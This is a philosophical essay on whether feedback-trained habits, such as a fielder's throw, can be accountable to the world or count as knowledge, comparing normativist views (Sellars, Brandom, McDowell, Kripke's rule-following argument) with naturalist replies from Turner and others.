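# Do habits formed through feedback count as knowledge? Normativist and naturalist accounts of accountability to the world

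## The question: is a trained habit answerable to the world?

A baseball fielder who stops a ground ball has a few seconds at most to get it to first base ahead of the batter. He throws by habit, without working out the angle of his arm. He has made the throw thousands of times, and the good and bad throws have shaped how he throws now. Philosophers disagree about whether such a habit can be right or wrong about anything, as a belief can, and whether a person who has it thereby knows something.

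Naturalists and normativists disagree about this question. Naturalists, in the sense used here, hold that the kinds of facts the sciences describe can explain both knowledge and how a state of mind comes to be about something. Normativists hold that knowing something and having a thought about something are essentially matters of what someone ought to think or do, and that no purely factual account captures them.

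The example of the fielder comes from *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism*, a 2014 essay in *Tradition & Discovery* by Stephen Turner, a naturalist. The essay reviews *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), a book by the philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton. Tacit knowledge is what people are said to know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous.

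Turner writes that the whole point of the fielder's practice is to take in the feedback from each throw and so improve the habit. The world therefore shapes the disposition the fielder acts from, and Turner thinks the same holds for habituation in general. He concludes that habits are "accountable to the world" in "whatever factual, non-normative sense" the notion can be given. Turner expects normativists to object that feedback is not real accountability, because accountability is a normative concept, but he thinks this would show only that accountability is not an empirical concept.

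Gascoigne and Thornton take the opposite view. In *Second natures*, a chapter of the book, they say that tacit knowledge "deserves the label 'knowledge' because of its content", and in *Tacit knowledge*, Thornton (2022) again requires that knowledge have a content that someone knows. Habits and dispositions fail this condition because, by Turner's account, Gascoigne and Thornton treat them as non-conceptual and therefore without content. Turner is an opponent, but Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review written from a Polanyian standpoint, also reads the book as saying that tacit knowledge is knowledge because it has content that a person can articulate.

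A normativist need not say that fielders are ignorant. In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, Thornton (2020) lists throwing and catching a ball among the things people commonly call tacit knowledge, and he grants that they seem to express some form of knowledge. In his own theory, tacit knowledge is practical and has a conceptual structure. He and Gascoigne do not accept that a habit alone could be enough for knowledge.

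### The terms of the dispute

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a glass that would shatter if struck. The blow is the stimulus condition, the shattering is the manifestation, and the glass can be fragile for a century without either happening. The fielder likewise keeps his disposition while he sleeps. Some philosophers add that a fragile glass keeps its disposition to break even inside packing material that would save it from the blow. If they are right, a disposition can fail to manifest even when its stimulus condition occurs. The glass makes no mistake when this happens, and the normativist suspects that the same is true of a trained disposition.

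A habit is a disposition that a person or animal has acquired by repetition and exercises without deliberating. Experimental psychologists use the word more narrowly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) contrasts habits with goal-directed actions, which typically change when the outcome loses its value to the person acting. Habits in this narrower sense are inflexible and can continue even then. The fielder's throw might not be a habit in this sense. If the umpires announced that outs at first base no longer counted, he would presumably stop throwing there within a play or two, however ingrained the movement was. Turner plainly means the wider sense, as do the other participants in this dispute.

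In habit formation, feedback is an effect of a response that changes the disposition to give that response again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the word more broadly in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book on cybernetics, for any method of controlling a system by "reinserting into it the results of its past performance". He distinguished the ordinary feedback of control engineers, in which the results serve only as numbers for regulating the system, from feedback that changes the general method and pattern of performance, which he was willing to call learning.

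The fielder's practice is learning by Wiener's test. *Cerebellar Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Applied over Multiple Days* describes a laboratory version of it in an experiment on motor learning. People threw a tennis ball overhand at a bull's-eye one centimetre across on a wall six metres away. Red chalk on the ball marked where each throw landed, and the throwers used the distance from the centre to bring the next throw closer. That distance measured error because the experimenters had told them to aim for the centre. If the instruction had been to hit the top left corner, the same marks would have represented different errors.

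Content is what a state represents, and a state with content can be correct or incorrect. The fielder's belief that the runner is slow has content, and it is false if the runner is fast. The bruise that a bad bounce left on his shin has a cause but no content. A doctor might learn something about the ball from the bruise, but the bruise can't be correct or incorrect.

A concept is, roughly, a general idea that a thinker can use in many different thoughts. Someone with the concept *green* can apply it to a lawn, withhold it from snow, and see that whatever is green is coloured. Normativists emphasize the last of these abilities. They hold that someone who calls a thing green ought to accept that it is coloured, whether or not she feels inclined to say so. Turner quotes a phrase from this tradition that describes concepts as "fraught with ought". Conceptual content is content made of concepts,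 and normativists think that only creatures able to give and ask for reasons have it. Turner remarks in a note that when normativists write "content" they mean conceptual content. There is a large literature on whether any other kind exists, and the inference from "non-conceptual" to "without content" holds only if none does.

"Norm" is also ambiguous. Here it means a standard for what ought to happen, or what someone ought to think, as opposed to what does happen. The rule that drivers should stop at a red light is an example. A naturalist may want a more modest notion. In *The Tacit and the Explicit*, a reply to three critics, Turner quotes a definition of a norm as a propensity to feel shame, and to expect sanctions from other people, at the thought of behaving in a forbidden way. A norm of that sort is a psychological fact about a group, and an anthropologist could establish that it exists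 without taking a view on how the group's members ought to behave.

The last term is the "space of reasons", which the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in a space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", not to describe it empirically. In his example, a man named Jones looks at something and says "This is green". Even if Jones says this only when green things are in front of him, Sellars thinks he doesn't yet have observational knowledge. Jones must also know that remarks like his are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions, so that he could offer that fact as a reason. Robert Brandom and John McDowell, the best-known normativists in this dispute, build on Sellars.

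### Three ways of being accountable

Turner's wording divides accountability into a factual sense and a normative one, but there are three senses to distinguish, because the normative one combines two things that can occur separately even in ordinary cases. A disposition is open to correction if the results of acting on it change it. A state has correctness conditions if the world has to be a certain way for the state to be correct. A person is answerable for reasons if others can properly ask her to justify what she said or did, and can hold it against her if she has no justification to offer. People arguing about "accountability to the world" easily talk past each other, partly because the first sense applies to dispositions, the second to states and the third to people.

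A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off again when the room has warmed up. Results guide it from minute to minute, but this is feedback only in the control engineer's sense. Its disposition is the same after ten winters as when it was installed, so it is not open to correction. It is less clear whether it has correctness conditions. If a candle burns under it, the heating stays off in a freezing room, and it is natural to say that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong. Yet the metal strip inside has bent exactly as far as its own temperature makes it bend, so perhaps the only thing wrong is that the room is too cold for its owner. In either case, the thermostat cannot give reasons for what it does.

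Wiener used an animal in a maze to illustrate what he called feedback of policies, as opposed to feedback of single actions. The animal has to register whether its general plan of running has worked on the whole, and change the plan if it has not. Suppose a rat has always found food in the left arm of a maze, and overnight the experimenter moves the food to the right arm. In the morning the rat turns left. We could say that the rat took the food to be on the left and was wrong. We could also say that earlier meals had made left turns more likely, so the rat turned left and went hungry. On the second description, the rat failed to get food but made no error, because nothing in the rat represented where the food was.

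Psychologists would first ask whether the rat was acting from habit or pursuing a goal. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of animal research, goal-directed actions apparently involve a representation of the goal in memory, while habits do not. If so, a rat acting from habit is harder to call wrong than one pursuing a goal. This doesn't settle the philosophical question, because a normativist can still ask what justifies calling the thing in the rat's memory a representation. Neither rat responds to reasons, so an experimenter who scolds it only adds another consequence of its action.

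A witness who testifies in court that the car was green is a different case. Her statement has a correctness condition, since it is true if the car was green and false otherwise. She is also answerable for reasons. Counsel will ask how far away she stood, what the light was like, and whether she can tell green from blue under a street lamp. If she has no reply, her testimony loses its standing even if the car was in fact green. This is very nearly Jones's situation. But she may not be open to correction. She might testify once, go home and never learn what colour the car was, and nothing about how she judges colours would change. So someone can be fully accountable in the sense normativists care about without getting any feedback.

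The fielder is the awkward case. He is open to correction, which normativists need not deny. He is also answerable for reasons, up to a point. If the manager asks why he threw to first and not to second, he can say that the runner from first had too big a start. If the manager asks why his elbow was at that height, he may have nothing to say, and it would be odd to hold that against him. So the demand for reasons applies to his decision to throw to first, but it is much less clear that it applies to the habit with which he carried out the decision. McDowell thinks it makes no sense to separate the habit from the decision in this way. According to Turner, McDowell holds that even an expert's unreflective throw to first base puts into practice the concept of a thing to do.

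The two camps disagree about whether the fielder's habit has correctness conditions. Nobody disputes that his beliefs about the runner do. Suppose he spent the winter practising with balls that were slightly too heavy, and in his first game of the spring every throw sails over the first baseman's head. One can say that his arm had the weight of the ball wrong. One can also say that practice had fitted his arm to heavy balls and he then threw a lighter one, in which case his arm was no more wrong about the ball than a key cut for one lock is wrong about another. Turner's remarks about practice establish that feedback corrects the habit, but they don't settle which description is right, because feedback would have produced the same arm and the same wild throws either way. Gascoigne and Thornton require tacit knowledge to have content, and therefore correctness conditions. They also place it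 inside the space of reasons, which is a further requirement.

The question is whether a habit can be wrong about something or can only fail. Everyone agrees that the spring throws missed. They disagree about whether the misses were also mistakes about the ball, and whether a history of correction could ever be enough to make them mistakes.

Is a habit knowledge if it keeps succeeding? A reliable arm may be all anyone could want from a fielder, but Sellars did not think reliability was enough to make Jones's remarks about green things knowledge.

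The last question is whether the answers carry over to trained machines. Wiener's examples of learning included such a machine, a telephone system at Philips in Holland that adjusted its service to the record of past calls. Much of today's artificial intelligence is trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which responses followed by reward become more probable. The same mathematics has also been used to explain human skill. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued for decades that expert action needs no concepts, appealed to reinforcement learning models of the brain in his dispute with McDowell, in a note that Turner quotes. If such a process shapes both the fielder's arm and a machine's responses, then feedback should give the machine whatever it gives the fielder, unless something else about the fielder makes the difference.

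## The normativist case: only what has conceptual content can be held to account

Normativists think the difference is that the fielder has concepts, which he can use to say where he was throwing and why. They give four arguments that a habit without concepts cannot be accountable to the world. The arguments have different premises and weak points, so a naturalist who can answer one may not be able to answer another.

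### Classifying without understanding

Iron rusts in wet air but not in dry air, so it reliably sorts its surroundings into two kinds. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’s Two-Ply Account of Observation*, uses this example to show that reliable sorting alone is not knowledge. Thermostats and land mines also respond to some conditions and not to others, and nobody credits them with knowledge of their surroundings.

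He then imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever something red is in view, and to do so as accurately as a person. Both have what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a dependable tendency to respond one way to one kind of thing and differently to others. But the person has made a claim, and Brandom thinks the parrot has only made a noise. Someone who calls a thing red commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and if she knows that it is scarlet, she has a reason for calling it red. The parrot doesn't connect its noise with anything in this way. We could ask it why it thinks the thing is red, but it hasn't taken a position for the question to challenge.

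The parrot matters more than the iron to the dispute about habits, because nothing ever corrected the iron. The trainer presumably shaped the parrot's response with rewards over many trials, much as the results of the fielder's throws shaped how he throws. If Brandom is right about the parrot, a history of correction is not enough to turn a response into a claim.

The normativist argument has two premises. The first is that reliable sorting is not enough for judgment, since iron reliably rusts in wet conditions without judging that they are wet. The second is that judgment also requires a practical grasp of what follows from it, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. A bare habit includes no such grasp, so on this view it involves no judgment that anyone could dispute.

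Brandom supports the distinction between disposition and judgment with Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop. John can tell green ties from blue ones until the shop installs electric lighting. Under the new lights he is inclined to call some blue ties green, as he discovers when he takes them outside. So he learns to say only that such a tie "looks green". On Brandom's reading, John still has the disposition that once made him say "It's green", but he no longer endorses the claim. A trainer could also teach a parrot to say "looks green" under electric light, but the parrot would only be making another noise, not withholding endorsement from a claim.

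Naturalists mostly attack the second premise. In *Brandom's Burdens*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask which inferences someone has to grasp in order to have a concept. It can't be all of them, since Brandom includes inferences that are good because of how the world works, such as the one from lightning now to thunder soon, and nobody knows every inference of that kind about lightning. If having a concept required that, Fodor and Lepore write, only God would have any. Brandom can't count only the inferences that hold in virtue of meaning, perhaps the one from "dog" to "animal", because he wants to explain meaning in terms of inference. He says that mastery comes in degrees, and that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does. Fodor and Lepore answer that he still has to explain what makes it the same concept that he and the metallurgist have.

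If mastery comes in degrees, it matters a good deal where it begins, and the parrot example doesn't help locate that point. In *Making Meaning*, a dissertation on how words get their meanings, Reinikainen (2024) objects that a creature can have reasons without being able to give or ask for them. A dog can't describe what it is doing with a bone, but it may still be doing it for a reason. The parrot is good evidence that responding reliably is not sufficient for content, but much weaker evidence that language is necessary. A skilled habit could fall somewhere between reliable response and language.

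### Why past behaviour does not fix a standard

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells her that she should have answered 5, if she means by "plus" what she has always meant by it. The sceptic suggests that she used to mean a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

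x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus agree on every sum the woman has ever done. Both give 22 for 12 and 10, and both give 110 for 55 and 55. But for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5, so her past answers can't show which function she meant. She may say that she was following a rule and is applying it again, but the same problem arises for the rule. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying of his own past that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

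The sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect, but asks what fact about her made plus the function she meant. A natural answer is that she was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. This answer matters for the fielder because, if it works, a disposition can settle what counts as correct.

Kripke thinks the appeal to dispositions fails, partly because dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a speaker would die before she finished reading them, and she has no disposition to add those. Suppose N is a number too large for her to handle, and N replaces 57 in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the new function agrees with addition wherever she has any disposition to add, so both functions fit everything she would say as well as everything she has said.

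People are also disposed to make mistakes. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) gives the example of Johnson, an adult who never outgrew a childhood tendency to forget to carry. Given 68 + 57, he adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, and arrives at 115. He would have given the same answer yesterday. Yet he understands what addition is, and answers correctly when asked whether it is associative. We would naturally say that Johnson means addition but does it badly. If his dispositions determined what he meant, he would mean some other function that gives 115 for 68 + 57, and he would be computing it correctly.

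Kripke's last objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will or would say, whereas the relation of meaning to future use "is normative, not descriptive". If someone means plus by "+", she ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, whatever she will actually say.

Applied to habits, the argument runs as follows:

1. A response can be correct or incorrect only if something settles which responses would be correct.
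2. Neither past behaviour nor present dispositions settle this, because they fit several standards at once and include tendencies to err.
3. A bare habit consists of nothing but a disposition and the history that produced it.

So no response that comes from a bare habit is correct or incorrect.

*Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach 2012) sets out and defends Brandom's more general version. It starts from a regress. If acting correctly always meant following an explicit rule, people would need a further rule for applying the first one correctly, and another for applying that. Some standards must therefore be implicit in what people do. Such a standard can't just be a regularity in behaviour, with mistakes as departures from it, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many regularities, and whatever a creature does next will fit some of them. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering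 problem, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result.

Ordinary practice can fit two standards equally well. If a fielder practises all winter with only heavy balls, his throws fit both "get the ball to first base" and "get a ball of this weight to first base", because any throw that misses by one standard also misses by the other.

A naturalist in Turner's position could appeal to future correction instead of the past, and suggest that the correct response is the one a habit would settle into if correction continued. The fielder's arm will get used to the lighter ball in a week or two. Johnson will presumably withdraw his answer if someone counts out 68 matches and then 57 more in front of him. This proposal is better than the simple one Kripke attacks, because it allows a present disposition to be mistaken. But correction can also go wrong. A teacher who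 also forgot to carry would confirm Johnson in his error, and we can't rule out such teachers by saying that only correct corrections count. The proposal looks more promising for throwing than for arithmetic, because where a ball lands doesn't depend on a teacher's judgement. Even so, a fielder whose team-mates cheered his wildest throws might settle into throwing wildly. In her answer to Kripke, Ruth Millikan tries to find a standard that doesn't shift in this way by appealing to what selection favoured a mechanism for doing.

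The complaint about "ought" is easier for a naturalist to resist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), critics reply that "correct" may only sort uses of a word into two kinds, such as true and false. If "green" means green, then calling a red thing green is false, and whether the speaker ought not to have done so is a separate question. This reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problems about finitude and error. A naturalist who wants only to sort Johnson's answers into true and false still has to explain why 115 is false.

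The argument is also a problem for normativists, because it doesn't apply only to habits. Kripke's sceptic also rejects mental images, distinctive inner experiences and the grasp of an abstract meaning as facts that could make it plus that someone meant. A person with concepts is therefore in the same position as the fielder's arm until someone explains what settles the standard for concepts. Kripke attributes a way out to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work his book interprets. We give up looking for such a fact, and we may say that the woman means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough. Reinikainen reviews the attempts to supply the missing fact, including recent and sophisticated dispositional ones, and concludes that none has yet succeeded. If he is right, a normativist can't use the argument against habits without first explaining how people escape it.

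### Excuses and justifications

The third argument concerns how the world affects us in perception. Sellars used the name "Myth of the Given" for a view of knowledge he found in much of the history of philosophy. On this view, we know some facts without inferring them or needing to know anything else, and those facts are the final court of appeal for every other claim about the world. Many empiricists thought sensations provided these facts. On their view, someone who has a sensation of a red patch knows, merely by having it, that something is red.

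Sellars pointed out that these empiricists were inclined to believe three things that can't all be true:

- To sense a red patch is already to know, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense red patches.
- People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of some kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Newborn babies have sensations, and classifying things takes training, so it seems best to give up the claim that sensing is knowing. Sensations may still be necessary for knowledge of colours, but they aren't examples of it.

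Sellars holds that Jones's remark "This is green" expresses knowledge only if Jones knows that his remarks of this kind are reliable. This requirement seems to lead to a regress, because Jones could only have learned that he is reliable from earlier observations, and those would have needed the same backing. Sellars replies that Jones didn't have to know anything at the time. As a child he said "This is green" in front of green things out of acquired habit. Later, when he has the concepts, he can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that he is reliable. On this account, knowledge depends on a long history of trained verbal habits, but the habits were not knowledge while he was acquiring them. A normativist would want to say something similar about the fielder's years of practice.

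McDowell turned the point into a claim about experience in general. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argued that if the world merely struck us from outside, the impact could excuse our beliefs but not justify them. He compares this to a person who turns up in a place from which the authorities have banished her. If a tornado dropped her there, nobody can blame her, but the tornado doesn't show that she had a right to be there. Likewise, if a bare impact produced a belief, the believer couldn't help holding it but would have no reason to think it true.

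The problem extends beyond knowledge to all thought about the world, as McDowell explains in the opening lecture of *Reason and Nature* (McDowell and Willaschek, 2000). He thinks many philosophers are attracted to two ideas. The first is that our thinking can be correct or incorrect about the world only if it answers to experience, as a defendant answers to a court. The second is that an experience is a natural event, and a natural event can't act as a court. Together they imply that nobody ever thinks about the world, which is absurd. The American philosopher Donald Davidson avoided this conclusion by dropping the first idea, whereas McDowell drops the second. In his view, people acquire a "second nature" when they learn a language, and from then on their experiences draw on their concepts. A fielder who sees that his throw has gone wide has an experience with the same content as the judgment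 "It has gone wide", so the experience can support the judgment.

The premises that bear on habits are that accountability requires a rational relation to the world and that bare causes do not provide one. Suppose the fielder's throw sails high and his next one comes out slightly lower. Seeing the high throw gave him a reason to believe he had missed, but he did not reason his way to releasing the ball a moment later. "Because the last one was high" gives only the cause of that change, which in McDowell's terms can at best excuse it, not justify it.

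Fodor and Lepore hold that causes can justify beliefs. If a thermometer reads 105 degrees, it is rational to believe that the room is hot. Thermometers don't work on the sun or near absolute zero, but they are reliable in ordinary rooms, and Fodor and Lepore see no reason why a reliable procedure shouldn't be enough to justify a belief. A normativist will reply that the reading justifies the person's belief only because she knows what thermometers are for. The objection therefore depends on the general view that reliability can justify beliefs, which Sellars had already rejected in Jones's case.

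Another reply seems to me stronger for habits, if "me" is any naturalist who would rather not argue about justification.

Such a naturalist can argue that a map showing a bridge where there is none is wrong, even though a map cannot give reasons. Being wrong is therefore different from lacking a justification, and the argument from bare impacts establishes only that the fielder's arm lacks a justification. The normativist answers that a map can be wrong only because people made it and read it as a map, whereas nobody made the fielder's arm to be read.

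### Standards that a subject can find violated

The philosopher John Haugeland argued that thinking about an object requires a commitment. He develops the idea through chess in *Truth and Rule-Following*, an essay in *Having Thought* (1998). A player who sees a piece as a bishop holds it to the rules for bishops. Suppose she glances at the board and the bishop that has been on light squares all game seems to be on a dark one. She can't accept this, because no legal move could have put it there. She looks again, wonders whether she has mistaken another piece for it, and asks whether somebody knocked the table. If impossible positions kept turning up, she would eventually have to admit that what was happening wasn't chess.

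Haugeland thinks that objects in general are like this. To take something as an object is to have standards for what is possible for it and to refuse to tolerate apparent violations. The argument about habits then has two premises. First, a response is about an object, and not merely triggered by it, only if the subject can discover a conflict between what she seems to find and what she takes to be possible. Second, she can discover a conflict only if she has committed herself to standards that rule something out. A pigeon that had learned to peck at bishops would peck at the impossible one too. If pecking stopped producing food, the pigeon would peck less, but it would not have found anything wrong with the board.

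The fielder has such standards. If he threw a ball normally and it dropped straight down after ten feet, he would pick it up to see what was wrong with it. By itself, his throwing habit would only start to adapt to balls that drop.

One objection is that a subject can make an error without being able to discover it. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car has a false belief even if she never finds out. Fodor and Lepore make the related point against Brandom that representation already involves a standard, since some representations are misrepresentations. Haugeland could reply that the witness is the sort of person who could find out, and that we wouldn't credit her with beliefs about cars otherwise. That may be true of witnesses, but he still has to prove it for all other subjects.

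A second objection is that commitment may be nothing more than a further disposition. In a passage that Reinikainen quotes, Davidson imagined a woman who talks as other people do but feels no more obliged to than she does to walk upright. She would still be intelligible, so "what magic ingredient", he asked, does holding oneself responsible add? We can ask the same about the chess player, who looks twice, checks the table and eventually gives up the game. If that is all her commitment comes to, then an animal that stops and investigates when something is odd has some of it too. If there is more to it, Haugeland needs to say what. The best candidate is probably that a player who gradually got used to illegal positions would have let her standards slip, whereas a disposition can fade without any such failure. But this is Kripke's problem about error again, and it needs a separate solution.

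### Feedback among people

Normativists do take feedback into account. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that Brandom had made knowledge too passive, as if we simply received facts from the world. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom agrees that this would be a mistake. He accepts that people have to act to find things out, and that cognition belongs to "a feedback governed cycle of cognition, action, cognition".

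Brandom disagrees with someone like Turner about how the result of an action corrects the person who acts. A person who makes a claim has to draw consequences from it, including what will happen if she does certain things. She then acts, and sometimes the outcome is incompatible with what she claimed. Suppose the fielder believes that the ball is an ordinary one and that his usual throw will therefore reach first base. He throws and sees the ball sail into the stands. His beliefs now can't all be true, so he has to give one up. On Brandom's view, the result corrects him because it contradicts something he had committed himself to. His throwing motion will also adjust, but that adjustment doesn't involve giving up a commitment.

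Brandom also thinks that the facts were there before anyone made claims about them. He gives a social explanation of their authority, that is, of what it is for people to treat their claims as answering to the facts. In his account, we each keep two records of another person's commitments. One lists the commitments she thinks she has made, and the other lists those she has really made, given the facts as we see them. If Ann promises her ticket to the tallest person in the room and wrongly thinks that this is Bob, she believes she owes it to Bob, but the rest of us can see that she owes it to Carol. In Brandom's account, people can be wrong without knowing it because these two records can differ.

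This leaves the question of how the commitments being recorded arose. As Kiesselbach tells it, Brandom begins with creatures that reward and punish one another's behaviour. Their sanctions gradually become symbolic, and the creatures start to approve and disapprove of one another's approvals. All of these are dispositions that a biologist could describe. But if the account contains only such dispositions, it yields only regularities, and Brandom has argued that regularities don't determine a standard. If he adds that some of the sanctions are correct, he has assumed what he set out to explain. Gideon Rosen compared the result to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't help anyone determine whether a painting is authentic.

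Kiesselbach replies that the practice is circular but the explanation of it is not. His example is money. A dollar note has value because many people are disposed to exchange goods for it, and one person's willingness would not be enough. Once enough people have this disposition, any one of them can be wrong about what something is worth. Someone who says that a new Rolls-Royce is worth only a thousand dollars is mistaken, even if he wouldn't pay more for it himself. So people's attitudes together create a standard that any one person's attitude can fail to meet.

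The traders' dispositions also act on one another, in what Kiesselbach calls converging feedback loops. If an economist announces that a dollar is worth one loaf of bread when everyone else would give two, traders will hurry to buy her dollars for a loaf each. In a small market the price may move towards hers, and in a large one she will end up poor. Either way, she can't protest that she was only describing the market, because saying what a dollar is worth shows how one is prepared to trade. Kiesselbach thinks that words work similarly. If a waiter brings tea to a customer who ordered water, and insists that tea is water, the customer can tell him what "water" means in a restaurant. Her remark both describes a standard and brings the waiter's use into line with it. Talk of what is correct is therefore a way of calibrating people's dispositions against each other, and a theorist who talks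 this way is taking part in the process.

This is an ingenious answer to Rosen, but Kiesselbach admits that his account no longer explains norms from the outside and now describes what people do when they talk about norms. He also deals with Kripke too quickly. He says that a disposition covering infinitely many cases is not puzzling, since clocks and computers have such dispositions too, if we overlook the fact that they wear out. Kripke's sceptic would not overlook this, because a machine that will break down before it reaches N fits plus and the revised quus equally well.

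Reinikainen, who began his dissertation as a supporter of Brandom and changed his mind largely through reading Turner, argues that Kiesselbach confuses successful communication with the existence of binding norms. Even if two speakers must treat each other as bound by standards in order to understand each other, it doesn't follow that they are bound, and an alien observer might explain everything they do without supposing so. Kiesselbach imagines a Martian who knows the location of every particle on Earth and can predict everything that people will say about meaning. He thinks the Martian still need not know what our words mean, because it takes no part in the practice. The two philosophers agree about what such an observer could predict, but not about whether it would be missing anything.

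If Kiesselbach is right, feedback can create standards after all, provided it comes from other people. A naturalist will ask why feedback from a ball can't create them too. Kiesselbach could answer that people's corrections are themselves open to correction. A fielder who sees his throw sail over the first baseman's head has nobody to argue with, but if a coach tells him the throw was bad, he can argue, a team-mate can take his side, and the coach may change his mind.

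## The naturalist case: correction by results is a fact, and truth is not a norm

Turner would treat an argument with a coach as more feedback. A throw can fail because the ball misses its target or because other people won't accept it as correct. Turner counts both as failures of "pragmatic" correctness, which he thinks is the only kind habits have.

The philosopher David Papineau defends naturalism differently from Turner. He agrees that people ought to judge in some ways and not in others. But he thinks that truth is an ordinary descriptive property, and that these "oughts" come from our reasons for caring about truth. An objection that works against Turner may therefore not work against Papineau.

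### What training passes on

Turner developed his theory of habit to criticize a way that sociologists and philosophers often explain what the members of a group do. They say that the members share a culture, a paradigm or a set of presuppositions, which is tacit because nobody in the group can fully state it. Turner (2013), in *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, sets out the usual argument that people communicate and couldn't do so without a shared framework, so they have one.

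Turner thinks this argument confuses two claims. Communication may well require something tacit in each speaker, but it doesn't follow that every speaker has the same thing. For that, some process would have to copy a very complicated framework from one head to another without error, which Turner calls "little short of magical". Even explicit communication is full of errors, and a learner has only what she can see and hear of other people and the results of her own attempts.

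Training can at best get people to perform alike. Two people who learned to drive from the same instructor may both brake smoothly at a red light, one by watching the car in front and the other by feeling the pedal. The instructor corrects how they stop, so as long as both stop well, she has no reason to make their underlying habits the same. Turner expects learning from experience to produce even more variety, because nobody arranges the feedback to make people alike. He explains rituals in the same way. Praying together gives worshippers habits that look alike from outside but differ from one person to the next, and it doesn't depend on their already sharing a framework.

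Some learning seems not to involve feedback. The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss noticed that women in Paris began to walk differently after American films arrived, though the films gave them no feedback on how they walked. Turner thinks mirror neurons may explain such cases. These brain cells fire both when a person makes a movement and when she sees someone else make it. But he argues that they let people copy only what is visible, and only imperfectly. Dancers and non-dancers mirror different things when they watch the same movement, and millions of people have watched Tiger Woods swing a golf club but can't swing like him.

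Turner's argument is a good one against the idea that people have identical frameworks in their heads. It is less effective against Brandom and McDowell, because it closely resembles Kripke's. Both arguments start from the fact that the same outward performance is compatible with different things inside the performer. Turner concludes that people who perform alike need not have anything else in common. A normativist can conclude instead that a standard isn't something inside people, just as a speed limit applies equally to all drivers, however different their driving habits are.

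Turner answers that a speed limit is an explicit norm that somebody with authority enacted, and he doesn't object to norms of that kind. A tacit norm has no legislator, so he asks where its authority could come from. Sellars appealed to a group's collective intentions, and Brandom to a society's reactions. Turner takes the variety of such answers as a sign that the problem is misconceived.

### Infants and second basemen

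According to normativists, a child who has learned English ought to call only green things green, though as a newborn she had no obligation to use English words correctly. In his essay for the Polanyi Society's journal, Turner asks how the obligation arose. She learned English by trial and error, a psychological process that changed what she was inclined to say but added no obligation. The norms of English couldn't have guided her learning either, because she didn't yet grasp them. Evolution raises a similar puzzle, since at some point animals without norms must have had descendants with them. McDowell says that people acquire conceptual capacities as they master a language. Turner replies that this only looks like an empirical claim, because McDowell isn't using "conceptual" in a psychological sense. Turner regards the moment when a child comes to recognise the normativity of reason as a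 fiction.

A normativist could deny that the account is missing anything. A girl who learns chess from her grandfather begins by pushing the pieces around. She learns only through trial, error and correction, and there may be no particular moment when she starts to play chess. Yet by the end she can make an illegal move, which she couldn't do at the beginning. So learning can bring someone under a norm even if no single step does.

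Turner would presumably reply that the rules of chess are written down and that the grandfather already plays by them. This seems right. The comparison helps explain how a child joins a community that already has norms, but not how the first people came to have them.

Turner also asks what difference it would make if human skills did involve norms from the start. McDowell holds that the practical skills of adult humans, unlike those of animals, are "permeated with rationality". He and Dreyfus argued about Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman who couldn't throw to first base if he thought about what he was doing. Dreyfus took the case to show that expert throwing involves no concepts. McDowell thought that Knoblauch's throws had put a concept into practice while he still had the skill, and that thinking became a problem only when it became detached from the activity. Turner objects that both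 descriptions fit everything Knoblauch did. If psychologists showed that expert players aren't conscious of how they throw, McDowell could say that rationality permeates unconscious action too. And since he finds rationality in everything adult humans do, he never has to explain how it got there.

Turner concludes that there is "no empirical difference" between habitual throwing and conceptualised throwing. This is true of a single throw but too strong as a claim about throwers. A ballplayer can say what he is trying to do, change his grip on a coach's advice, and hold on to the ball when he hears the umpire call time. A sea lion that has learned to toss balls through a hoop can do little of this. McDowell could fairly answer that such differences are what he means by "permeated". But a psychologist can also describe them as facts about how a habit is connected with speech and planning, and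 the predictions come from these facts.

### Rouse on practices

The American philosopher of science Joseph Rouse tries to keep norms without assuming that people have anything shared in their heads. According to the Metapsychology review of his book *How Scientific Practices Matter* (2002), he regards practices as "identifiable by their normative accountability". Several people's actions belong to one practice because each action can be a right or wrong response to the others. Rouse does not treat a practice as a regularity in behaviour, so the actions don't have to be alike.

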